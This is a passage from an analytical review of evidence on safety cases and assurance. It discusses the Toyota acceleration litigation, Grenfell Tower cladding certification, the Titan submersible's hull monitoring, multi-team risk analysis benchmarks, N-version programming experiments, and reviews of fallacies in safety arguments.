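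The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, commissioned NASA to look for a fault in Toyota's electronics. According to the National Academies, NHTSA combined NASA's work with its own analysis of complaints, warranty data and crash investigations. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, released in February 2011, identified no such fault. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that the only known causes of the unintended acceleration were sticking and trapped pedals.

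Others then stated the result more strongly. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, said there was "no electronic-based cause" of high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Toyota said its design ensured that acceleration without a command "cannot occur". But a limited search that finds no fault doesn't show that there is none. Koopman, a software expert who testified for the plaintiffs in the Bookout case, pointed out that NASA had limited time and information and had not exonerated the system (Koopman, 2014).

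The most important disagreement was about memory. A computer stores numbers as ones and zeros, and electrical noise or a stray particle can flip one of these bits, which could change a stored throttle setting from 5% to 69%. Hardware error correction guards against this by storing extra check bits. In a simple version, four data bits are arranged in a square, and each row and column has a check bit that makes its number of ones even. If one data bit flips, one row and one column become odd, and the chip corrects the bit where they cross. Software can add a second protection, called mirroring, by keeping another copy of an important number and comparing the two before using either.

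Michael Barr, an embedded software specialist, led the plaintiffs' examination of the 2005 Camry's source code and also used vehicle tests. His findings contradicted several things NASA had believed.

| Feature of the 2005 Camry | What NASA believed | What Barr reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware error correction in the main processor's memory | Present | Absent |
| Mirroring of critical numbers | Always done | Missing for some |
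| Memory reserved for the program's temporary data | Less than half used | Could overflow and corrupt other data |

According to Koopman, NASA credited the car with error correction, apparently because Toyota had said the car had it. He also noted that a second chip, which monitored the main processor, ran software that NASA did not analyse in its reports. Ladkin (2013), in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, read the testimony independently and gave the same account of the missing hardware protection.

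An analyst could reasonably dismiss a flipped bit as harmless if the system had error correction and complete mirroring, but otherwise has to trace its effects. The plaintiffs' experts argued that a flipped bit could stop one of the tasks that the processor runs in turn, and that losing this task could also disable the protections meant to catch a runaway throttle. This would be a common-cause failure. In the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr wrote that his team had found the kind of software defect that NASA could not find.

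The Oklahoma jury accepted this in October 2013. It awarded $1.5 million in compensation for each victim and found that Toyota had shown reckless disregard. The parties settled before the jury could decide on further damages.

The verdict did not settle what had happened in Bookout's car, because a civil jury has to decide only which account is more likely. Barr told the court that Bookout had not pressed the wrong pedal, which Toyota disputed. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a firm critical of Toyota, quoted a lawyer for the plaintiffs who said that skid marks showed she was braking. Skid marks are good evidence of braking, but they don't show what had opened the throttle or which pedal she pressed first. A flipped bit in working memory leaves no trace once the power is off, so the experts could show that the software could fail in this way, but not directly that it had.

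The evidence about error correction doesn't depend on what caused the crash. If Barr was right, the control failed on the third question, whether engineers had built it as described, and examining the electronics could have revealed this without an accident. NASA had far more expertise than most reviewers, but it seems to have relied on the manufacturer's word on this point.

Outsiders could not easily check either side's work. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to learn how the agencies had reached their conclusions. Barr said his 800-page report was not available outside the court system.

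### Grenfell Tower and the certified wall

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building with Reynobond 55 PE panels, made by the American company Arconic. The panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between thin aluminium sheets. Most had Celotex RS5000 foam insulation behind them. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, examined how such products had obtained certificates that helped sell them for tall buildings.

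Arconic sold the panel in two forms. Builders could rivet it flat to a frame, or fold its edges to make a tray called a cassette and hang that on the wall. Grenfell had cassettes, which performed much worse in fire. According to Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested*, they did badly in one fire test and then failed "catastrophically" in another in 2011. European fire classes run from A1, for materials that do not burn, down to F. In November 2013 the riveted panel achieved class C and the cassette class E.

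In January 2014 Arconic classified both the riveted and cassette forms of its panels as class E and told its sales teams to stop using the old class B rating from February. But a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private body that assesses building products, still relied on class B. The certificate covered both forms, although the class B rating came from a test of riveted panels. In April, Arconic's British salesperson gave this certificate to the team refurbishing Grenfell without mentioning the change.

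Celotex's certificate had a different problem. In Britain's large-scale fire test, technicians build a section of wall several storeys high, light a fire at the bottom and measure how quickly heat spreads upward. The result applies only to that combination of cladding, insulation, gaps and barriers. In 2014 Celotex tested a wall that included two sets of extra fire-resistant boards, but the published description omitted them, so readers could not tell what had helped the wall to pass. The Independent reports that the Inquiry found this was a "dishonest scheme" and that the Building Research Establishment, which ran the test, was complicit.

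Celotex was trying to enter a market that Kingspan dominated with an insulation foam called K15. Builders had used little K15 on Grenfell Tower, but the Grenfell Tower Inquiry examined it closely because the way Kingspan tested and sold it had influenced competitors. K15 had passed a fire test in 2005 as part of a wall whose outer layer did not burn, and Kingspan relied on that result to sell it for tall buildings with many other kinds of wall. Kingspan also changed the foam's composition in 2006 and kept using the 2005 result. Insulation that survives behind a sheet of cement may behave very differently behind polyethylene.

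Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council building inspectors, issued certificates for both foams. The Inquiry found that LABC had not taken basic steps to check the certificates' accuracy, and that the BBA had let its need to keep customers weaken its scrutiny. The Inquiry also criticised the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which was supposed to monitor certifiers. The local council's building control department then approved the work at Grenfell without properly examining the design or the choice of materials.

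On paper, the wall was supported by a laboratory report, a certificate from an accredited certifier and official approval. But each of these depended on the one before it, and anyone who traced them back would have reached a test of something other than this wall. Checking the original test report against the wall's drawings would have been far more informative than another certificate, although in Celotex's case the report itself left out the boards.

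The wall's specified materials were inadequate, since even flawless workmanship would not have stopped the polyethylene from burning. Arconic's own fire tests had shown that its panel was dangerous more than three years before the disaster. Cuffe's *Failed by incompetence, calculated dishonesty and greed* quotes the Inquiry's view that "systematic dishonesty" by manufacturers was a "very significant reason" why the tower had such dangerous cladding. Arconic's subsidiary denied concealing information or misleading certifiers, customers or the public. That dispute over intent doesn't change the test results, or the fact that the certificate still used class B after Arconic had abandoned that classification.

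### The *Titan*'s alarm

The *Titan* imploded on 18 June 2023 while descending to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people on board. The wreck lies 3,840 metres down, where the pressure is nearly 380 times that of the atmosphere. Most deep submersibles carry people in a steel or titanium sphere, which distributes the pressure evenly. OceanGate, the American company that built and operated the *Titan*, used a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end.

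The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) gives the fullest account of the submersible's engineering and describes a series of poor results before the final hull.

| Hull or model | How OceanGate's contractors made the cylinder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First full-size hull, 2018–2019 | Fibre wound through liquid resin | Cracked, then withdrawn |
| One-third scale model, July 2020 | Fibre supplied with resin already in it | Imploded at 2,800 metres |
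| Second scale model, August 2020 | Same method | Close to failure at 2,500 metres, where the test stopped |
| Final full-size hull, 2021 | Five one-inch layers, cured and glued together in turn | Survived a test equivalent to 4,200 metres |

OceanGate blamed the failed models on wrinkles in the fibre and adopted the layered method to reduce wrinkling. It never built a scale model this way or tested any layered hull to failure. Calculations predicted that the hull would implode at about 7,500 metres, but they assumed perfect geometry and perfectly aligned fibres. The only full-size test went just 9% deeper than the wreck. OceanGate also had no measurement of how many dives the hull could survive.

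The *Titan* reached the *Titanic* 13 times in 2021 and 2022. If every dive carried the same risk, 13 successes would rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only a chance of failure above about 21% per dive. They provided even less evidence of safety for a hull that might weaken with use.

OceanGate relied on monitoring to make up for what it didn't know. Eight acoustic sensors monitored the hull for sounds of small cracks, and strain gauges measured how much it deformed under pressure. The acoustic system counted each sound above a set level as a "hit". Thirty hits in one dive triggered a yellow warning, and 50 triggered a red one, after which the pilot was supposed to abort the dive.

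This safeguard would work only if a failing hull made enough noise early enough for the *Titan* to surface. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published in June 2026, found that OceanGate had never tested whether the system would consistently give enough warning. Engineers had set the alarm levels using the first hull and earlier models, which were made differently and had different flaws than the later hull. The system's count of noises also restarted with each dive and excluded those at the surface.

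On 15 July 2022, as the *Titan* came up from the wreck on dive 80, people inside it and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. Staff and passengers were told that the hull had shifted in its metal cradle. After looking at the data, OceanGate's chief executive told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." The *Titan* went back to the wreck twice that month and made a third, shallower dive.

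The instruments had recorded a burst of acoustic activity and a sudden jump in strain at about the time of the bang. OceanGate plotted the strain against time, beside a graph of depth, which made dives hard to compare. NTSB engineers later plotted the same measurements against depth, a standard way to study how a structure responds to load. Up to dive 80, the strain had followed a straight line. On the next three dives, some gauges showed a curve at depths of less than 500 metres and a straight line below that.

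The NTSB took this as a sign of delamination, a separation between the hull's glued layers. The separated layers could respond differently to the pressure near the surface, but behaved much like an intact wall deeper down. Damage through the hull's whole thickness would have changed the response at every depth.

The wreckage supports this reading. The cylinder had split between its first and second layers and between its third and fourth. On a recovered piece of the first layer, investigators found glue that had rubbed flat and debris from the wear, so the first and second layers had been sliding against each other before the implosion. Surplus ends that workers had trimmed off the new cylinder also had long gaps in the glue at the same two places, and OceanGate could have cut those ends open before the first dive.

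Titan's acoustic alarm never sounded on the dives after the bang, although the hull was probably already damaged, so the lack of an alarm was almost no evidence of safety. The strain gauges had provided much better evidence of the hull's condition, but OceanGate analysed the data in a way that hid it.

An outsider might have insisted on a better method. Classification societies are independent organisations that review a vessel's plans, witness important tests and inspect it again at intervals. OceanGate intended to have the *Titan* classed but dropped the plan in 2018. Its chief executive said classing would take too long and later called it too expensive. In a 2019 blog post the company argued that classing alone could not ensure safety, partly because it does not ensure that operators follow their procedures. This fair criticism of relying on certificates is a poor reason to have no outside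 review.

The *Titan*'s window shows that a certificate can still be useful. The manufacturer would certify the unusual design only to 1,000 metres, and OceanGate took it almost four times as deep. Investigators attributed the implosion to the hull rather than the window, but the missing approval was a clear sign that nobody had established a safe limit. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) states that no country had registered, certified or inspected the *Titan*.

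OceanGate had identified the hazard, since it fitted sensors to detect a weakening hull. But nobody had shown that the alarm's thresholds would suffice, so the alarm failed on the second question. The hull failed on the fourth because it deteriorated in service, and it may also have failed on the third, since workers had ground some wrinkles flat during manufacture.

### Accident reports as evidence

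These investigators could obtain material that an ordinary reviewer seldom sees. The Coast Guard's board questioned 26 witnesses over nine days of public hearings, and the NTSB's laboratory examined the recovered hull. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry compared the certificates with the manufacturers' test results and internal messages. The Toyota lawsuit let the plaintiffs' experts read the source code.

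Physical evidence and recorded data were particularly valuable where witnesses disagreed. Some OceanGate employees said that safety was a priority and that they could speak up, while others said the company ignored their concerns. The worn glue and the change in strain were evidence regardless of which employees were right.

Even this access had gaps. The Coast Guard learned of a large amount of video that might have helped, but could not compel the foreign citizens who owned much of it to hand it over. The implosion also destroyed the data from the last dive. The three agencies agree that the engineering was poor and the monitoring was misused, but because of these gaps they differ on how the hull failed. gCaptain reported that the Coast Guard named two possible points of failure, while the NTSB concluded that part of the hull had buckled. The NTSB also thought that the hull had suffered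 further damage after dive 82, perhaps from a winter outdoors or some 2,900 miles of towing, but could not determine the cause. The Canadian board placed more weight on damage that built up with each dive.

The evidence in the Toyota case is also better about the protection than about the crash. Accident reports are often more reliable in showing that a control was inadequate than in reconstructing the exact sequence of events.

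Hindsight is harder to correct for, because anyone who knows that the *Titan* imploded will interpret the bang on dive 80 as a warning, whereas the people on board had an innocent explanation for it. The best protection against hindsight is evidence that someone recognised the problem before the accident. In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations reported visible delamination in pieces cut from the first hull, and the company dismissed him within days. In 2019 its first director of engineering refused to approve an expedition in the cracked hull and also lost his job. Arconic downgraded its own panel before the Grenfell fire.

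Claims about what would have happened under better oversight lack that support. The Coast Guard was suitably cautious, writing that a prompt government response to the dismissed director's complaint "may have resulted" in OceanGate complying with the rules or abandoning the expeditions.

A more basic limitation is that investigators study failures and rarely count the similar cases that turned out to be sound. Suppose regulators approve 1,000 designs, five of them fail, and all five relied on an unrepresentative test. The reports on those five accidents would not show how many of the 1,000 designs relied on such a test. If 50 did, one in ten of them failed, and relying on the test is a strong warning sign. If 900 did, fewer than 1% of them failed, and a regulator who rejected them all would turn away 895 designs that never failed.

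Years without an accident can mislead too, as they did with the Nimrod. Arconic sold hundreds of thousands of square metres of its polyethylene panels in Britain, and the walls clad in them were not safe just because nothing had ignited them.

Besides the *Titan*, the NTSB lists nine submersibles that could dive below 4,000 metres as of 2023. All nine had followed a military standard or had a classification society review their design and operation. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Coast Guard Releases Audio of Lost Submersible's Implosion* describes the loss of the *Titan* as the first fatal accident in a deep-diving crewed submersible in five decades. That record favours outside review, but the *Titan* also had an unusual material and shape, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the difference came from review.

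## Studies of safety cases, analysts and reviewers

Accident inquiries start from a failure, so they reveal little about how well safety analysis works in ordinary cases. Some researchers have studied this directly by having several teams of analysts assess the same plant, testing separately written programs on the same inputs, and searching for flaws in the safety cases of systems that had not failed. These studies are few and mostly small, and many are decades old.

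### Several teams, one problem

In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised exercises in which separate teams analysed the same realistic problem. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) lists four of these exercises, on system reliability, common-cause failures, human error and the course of accidents.

In the exercise on system reliability, each team gave an error range for its results. According to Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of uncertainties in risk analysis of chemical establishments*, those ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates, which showed that the teams were overconfident. A regulator normally sees one team's analysis, so a misleading error range like these may be the only indication of uncertainty it has.

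For the exercise on common causes, ten teams studied the auxiliary feedwater system, a backup supply of cooling water, at the Grohnde reactor in Germany. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) says they had to identify, model and quantify failures that were not independent. Small differences of judgement matter greatly in such work. In the example of two shutdown channels, a 5% share of common-cause failures made the result 500 times worse.

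Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the exercise on human error described in Poucet's *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (1988). The teams broke the operators' work into tasks at different levels of detail, and the organisers needed three rounds before they could compare the results.

None of this shows which team was closest to the truth, because nobody knew the real failure rates. To address that, later studies had reactor crews handle simulated accidents at the Halden laboratory in Norway and compared their performance with the analysts' predictions. In the first of these studies, only one team applied each method, with one exception, so the organisers could not easily tell a weak method from a weak application of it.

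### Seven analyses of an ammonia store

The most detailed comparison is the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams, from organisations that included a regulator, a university and a consultancy, analysed the risks of a real ammonia store that supplied a fertiliser plant. The store had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten 100-tonne pressurised tanks, pipelines, and places to unload ships and trucks. The teams had the same documents, one site visit and a long exchange of questions and answers.

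Six teams calculated how often each of a set of accidents would happen. For one accident, the highest estimate was about 25,000 times the lowest.

Much of the spread came from teams interpreting the plant differently. One team analysed 10 metres of a pipe, while another analysed 900 metres of the same pipe. One assumed that ammonia flowed through it for 8,000 hours a year, while another assumed 20 hours. Some teams left out valves and flanges, or considered different causes of failure. Others chose different numbers from the same published data.

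The coordinators then asked the teams to recalculate with common figures for pipe length, hours of use and number of deliveries. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for five of the accidents.

| Accident | First round | With common figures |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe serving a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads ships | 1,400 | 615 |
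| Failure of the arm that unloads trucks | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that the remaining spread was basically a factor of 10 to 100, except for the truck-unloading arm. That is a fair description of the pipes, but their figures also show a factor of 615 for the ship-unloading arm. The spread for the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

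The truck-unloading arm shows how a more thorough analysis can look like an outlier. One team split the accident into four causes: the arm breaking, the truck moving by accident, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. Published failure data covered only the first, so the team guessed figures for the other three, and those guesses largely determined its result. Without this team, the highest estimate would have been only 40 times the lowest. But a truck could plausibly move off while still connected, and the other teams may have agreed more closely partly because their data left out such causes.

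The teams agreed much more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. All six that calculated frequencies ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely. The seventh team counted barriers, the independent faults or errors needed to cause each accident, and ranked the same rupture among the most likely because it had few barriers. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that this method ignores how strong each barrier is. A safety case that lists its design controls without showing how often each would fail has the same weakness.

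All seven teams also identified the most important hazardous events, although their lists differed substantially in detail. This is one of the more encouraging results for documented analysis, but it can't show whether all seven missed the same hazard.

Estimates of the consequences varied too. For a pressurised tank bursting in calm weather, one team estimated that the ammonia could still kill 1% of people at 570 metres, while another put that distance at 3,800 metres. For the refrigerated tank, the teams disagreed mainly because they interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some took it to mean that the whole contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one assumed that part of the roof failed.

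Some of these differences arose because the teams had less contact with the plant's staff than a real analysis would allow, and because the scenarios were ambiguously worded. Even after the rerun removed much of that ambiguity from the frequency estimates, differences of a factor of ten or more were common.

A frequency calculated by one team is therefore weak evidence that a plant meets a numerical limit, unless it is far below the limit. When results are far from the limit, teams can disagree about the number and still reach the same decision. The coordinators invented a dense population around the store and asked how many people would die in the kind of accident expected once in 100,000 years. The six teams' answers ranged from 20 to 2,000, all above the Dutch limit of 10 that the coordinators used for comparison, so every team would have found the risk too high.

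### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment testing the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program decided whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor, and had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million simulated inputs.

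Most of the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on a few of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

Redundancy still helped. On the experiment's figures, a system that uses three randomly chosen programs and fails whenever two or more are wrong would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, a rate 19 times lower than the average single program's. If the programs had failed independently, the system would have failed on about one input in a million, a rate more than 600 times lower than the single program's. A safety case that multiplied the individual failure rates would therefore have overstated the voting system's reliability by a factor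 of about 30.

Some of the shared failures occurred because more than one programmer took the shortcut of comparing two angles by their cosines. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but small angles have almost identical cosines, so rounding can make a computer treat different angles as equal.

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of this kind of redundancy, and several of his former students criticised the experiment for its small problem, its inexperienced programmers and a development process they considered less rigorous than the method required. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that the critics had misdescribed their work. They pointed out that they had rejected only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that multiple versions were useless.

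The criticisms are good reasons not to apply the factor of ten between observed and expected joint failures to professional software, but they provide much less support for assuming that programs fail independently. Better development would remove some shared mistakes, but the faults that survive may be the ones most programmers find difficult. Anyone who claims that two programs fail independently needs evidence about those programs, and the experiment showed that separate authorship is not enough.

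### Fallacies in three safety cases

Twenty years later, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) looked for faulty reasoning in real safety cases. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, they found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that reviewers could follow without specialist knowledge. One supported a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace, and another was a preliminary study of a safety case for the whole of that airspace. The third supported storing radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland.

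Two reviewers read each case separately, then agreed on which of their objections were valid. Adding up their results gives 45 fallacies.

| Type of fallacy | Reduced separation | Whole airspace | Opalinus Clay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons that do not support the claim | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Ambiguous or misleading language | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Key evidence left out | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Irrelevant material | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
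| Generalising from too little evidence | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Conclusion that does not follow | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Assuming the whole is safe because the parts are | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 14 | 2 | 45 |

The most common fallacy often involved confusing compliance with adequacy. For example, one claim in the case for reduced separation was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of the four supporting reasons were only that various aspects of the training had been specified. A specification can be inadequate, so only the fourth reason was relevant.

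The whole-airspace study argued that the airspace was safe because each region was safe. It did not consider what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next. Both reviewers noticed this omission. The Nimrod's fuel system and hot-air duct posed a similar problem.

The total of 45 flaws includes repeats. In the case for reduced separation, 15 of the 16 unsupported claims repeated the same inference. Counting that inference once leaves 31 separate flaws.

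The reviewers rarely found the same flaws. Both flagged only eight of the 45, partly because one reviewer stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times, while the other marked every instance. But they shared only five even of the 31 separate flaws. Each found two ambiguous passages in the case for reduced separation, and all four were different.

This small overlap suggests that both reviewers missed other flaws. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. On the adjusted count, one reviewer found 24 flaws and the other 12, with five in common. If each flaw was equally easy to find and the reviewers worked independently, the estimated total is

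24 × 12 ÷ 5 ≈ 58,

so both would have missed about 27. The estimate is very rough, because five is a small number and some flaws are easier to see than others. But it does suggest that one careful reader is not enough.

Greenwell and colleagues judged only the form of the arguments, so a flaw does not mean that the system was unsafe. For the two air-traffic cases, the reviewers read only the main diagrams, nine pages for one case and two for the other, so some of the missing evidence may have been in the text they left out. Both cases were also at an early stage. The reviewers found the Opalinus Clay case the most convincing of the three. One of its strengths was that it gave several different lines of argument for safety.

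Software that checks logic would probably not have caught these mistakes. Graydon examined the seven types and found that none was strictly a matter of logical form. To show the limits of automatic checking, he gave a program the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers. The program correctly deduced that the Desert Bank is next to a river. A person would see that "bank" has two meanings, but the program checks only whether the symbols match. Graydon also surveyed twenty papers that proposed writing such arguments in formal notation, and none offered substantial evidence of a benefit.

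### Defeaters found in published cases

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, looked for a wider range of weaknesses. They searched twenty years of research papers for safety arguments published with defeaters, which are doubts raised about an argument. They found many partial safety cases with no defeaters recorded. Including their own team's arguments about small drones, they had six arguments from ten papers. Two researchers independently labelled each defeater, then merged the labels into seven categories.

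| Category | Example of a doubt, mostly about small drones |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The battery is called healthy because it has never had a fault |
| Operating context | The wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery |
| Validity of the evidence | Tests of the maximum wind speed did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | The self-check was never required to cover the communications system |
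| Structure of the system | One electrical fault disables several functions, including the transmitter |
| Hostile action | Somebody deliberately jams the radio |
| Uncertainty | An unforeseen effect makes the drone misidentify obstacles |

A reviewer who has only the document can look for the logical fallacies. Finding problems in the other six categories usually requires knowledge of the drone, its surroundings or the way engineers tested it. The turbulence example resembles the nail test on the 787's battery, where a reader could not tell from the written result that the missing ground wire mattered. A reviewer who checks only the reasoning may therefore approve a well-reasoned argument based on an unrepresentative test.

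Gohar and colleagues do not report how common each category is, and a sample of six arguments could not establish that. Because they worked from published doubts, they could have missed kinds of weakness that nobody had written about. They tried the categories on a new safety case for a system that authorises drone flights, but left it to later research to test whether the list helps other reviewers find more problems. They also recognise that people who work through a fixed list may stop looking for anything outside it.

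### Stricter assurance levels and faults in code

Aviation software offers a natural test of whether a more demanding documented process produces better results. The industry's standard, DO-178B and now DO-178C, sets different levels of assurance, with level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic and level B for software whose failure could be hazardous. Level A requires more checks and more independence between developers and checkers. Its rule for testing decisions in the code is also stricter, because the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

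The best-known comparison comes from the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. After the developers had followed DO-178B, Britain's Ministry of Defence commissioned static analysis of the aircraft's software, which examines code without running it. Andy German of QinetiQ, which later advised on the Nimrod, reported in 2003 that the analysts still found errors that mattered for safety in level A code, and that they found no significant difference in anomaly rates between levels A and B. The programming language appeared to make more difference. Code in SPARK, a restricted version of Ada designed for analysis, had the fewest anomalies, and code in C had the most.

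The similar anomaly rates at levels A and B are evidence against assuming that the extra work for level A removes many more faults, but they don't show that the work is useless. Developers assign level A to the most critical functions, and if those are also the hardest to program, the extra work could be reducing faults even though the rates are similar. Only about 1% of the anomalies had implications for safety, so the overall rate is weak evidence about dangerous faults. The study also doesn't show what would happen without the standard, because levels A and B share most of its requirements.

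A better comparison would have several teams write the same software at different assurance levels and count dangerous failures in service. That would be very expensive, and the failures should be so rare that years of operation might not show a difference between the levels.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Leveson, Knight's partner in the 1986 experiment, became a prominent critic of safety cases. In a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, she argued that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She drew heavily on the Nimrod as an example. She preferred analysis that sets out to find how a system could be unsafe. She also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates".

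In a review that shares the title of Leveson's paper, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Wilkinson replied that Leveson gave no source for the claim about accident rates and that published North Sea data did not support it. The data he cited began only in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory, so neither side had a proper comparison of safety before and after the rules changed.

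Even complete records might not show whether safety cases reduce disasters. Wilkinson notes that injuries which keep people off work are a poor guide to the risk of explosions and large fires, while disasters are too rare to provide much data. Suppose a region averaged one major disaster every ten years before it introduced safety cases. If the new rules had no effect, the region would still have a 37% chance of going ten years without a disaster. By the rule of three, it would need about 30 years without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Over 30 years, technology, oil prices and the age of the platforms would also change.

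Leveson also cited the US Navy's nuclear submarines as an example of strict rules working well. Wilkinson replied that one organisation runs that fleet, which has only a few classes of vessel, whereas many companies run oil platforms, which are often unique. Detailed rules are easier to write for similar machines. He also argued that prescriptive rules share the weakness Leveson saw in safety cases, since people are still asked to believe that a system is safe, in this case because its operators followed the rules.

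Wilkinson largely agreed with her about confirmation bias, and said this was why British and Australian regulators challenge each case rigorously. That is a reasonable remedy, but it makes the value of a safety case depend on the reviewer, and the Nimrod's independent adviser had approved the work without reading it.

Wilkinson's main positive evidence was a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra for Britain's Health and Safety Executive. It found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some organisations had never examined their operations so systematically before writing a safety case. Opinions on safety culture were more mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review's title refers to "perceived" benefits and disadvantages, so it is better evidence of what people in the industry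 believed than of fewer accidents. Wilkinson was also not a neutral judge, because he had helped to develop the British offshore regime and was the main architect of Australia's offshore regulator.

A decade after Leveson's paper, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) of the University of York, a leading centre for work on safety cases, acknowledged that the evidence was still weak. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, they found almost no research on whether safety cases work better than other uses of the same money and effort. A NASA-funded review had collected seven claims about the benefits of safety cases, but it relied on published literature and interviews. They considered reports of successful projects "little more than detailed anecdotes" and warned that the field risked a crisis of legitimacy.

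They did not conclude that safety cases are ineffective. Most other safety methods have not been properly evaluated either, so the useful comparison is between one method and another in a particular setting. They sketched such a study for aircraft software, comparing three kinds of documentation:

- a structured safety case
- a detailed log of hazards showing that each risk is tolerable
- the records required by DO-178C

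Researchers would first measure engineers' understanding of how software could contribute to hazards, then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggested that a more rigorous argument might add little for the brakes of a piloted airliner, where engineers understand the problem well, but might prevent more failures in software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. If so, results from established technology would underestimate the value of safety cases for new technology.

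Habli and colleagues proposed this study as an illustration and did not carry it out. They expected it to be expensive and thought managers were unlikely to pay for the same assurance work twice. They recommended a more practical alternative, following real projects to see how a safety case affects decisions. An observer could record, for instance, whether writing the argument exposes a contradiction, whether the engineers then change the design, and whether they would have taken the same advice from a safety team with less standing in the company.

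Trials of reviewing are much cheaper than trials of whole safety cases, because researchers can plant known flaws in a document and count how many each reviewer finds. Greenwell and colleagues planned such trials with students and professional engineers, some of whom would use the list of fallacies. Graydon proposed similar experiments to measure how long reviews take, how many logical errors people miss and how closely assessors agree. These trials could show whether a checklist or a second reader improves a review. However, reviewers who catch every planted flaw might still miss a hazard that the researchers had not thought of.

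## Operating records compared with the written case: pumps, reactors, airliners and driverless cars

Accident reports leave out the units that never failed, and exercises that compare analysts don't show which team was right. A fleet's operating record helps with both problems because it includes the uneventful years and eventually yields a rate that anyone can compare with the prediction. However, some written cases contain no prediction precise enough to test against the record.

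### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers drugs or other fluids to a patient at a controlled rate. The FDA's design control rules required a design history file for every pump designed for the American market after June 1997. According to an FDA white paper, the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving pumps from 2005 through 2009, and manufacturers conducted 87 recalls. Fourteen were Class I, for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, and 70 were in the less serious Class II. The adverse event reports included more than 500 deaths, according to *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2010).

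An adverse-event report doesn't establish that the pump caused the harm, and two people may report the same event. Design history files didn't predict a failure rate, and the 56,000 reports can't be turned into one because nobody counted how many infusions went well.

The recalls and the FDA's engineering analysis are better evidence. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* concludes that many of the problems appeared to come from deficient design and engineering, and that they affected several manufacturers and types of pump. Software defects were among the most common. In one, called key bounce, the pump registers one key press twice, so a nurse who types 10 may get 100. A company could complete every step in the design rules and still miss this fault if its validation used only new keypads and careful testers.

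The FDA admitted that its case-by-case approach to infusion pumps had been inadequate. In 2010 it published draft guidance, which MD+DI identifies as *Total Product Life Cycle: Infusion Pumps*, asking manufacturers to submit safety assurance cases with their applications. It finalized the guidance in December 2014. Manufacturers now had to argue why their controls were enough for each hazard.

Little is known about the results. The FDA's later web page, also called *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, reports that the agency "has been successful in carrying out these actions", which were to set extra requirements, help manufacturers improve their devices and make users more aware of the risks. Carrying out the actions does not show that they reduced harm, and no published study appears to compare design-related recalls of pumps approved with and without an assurance case.

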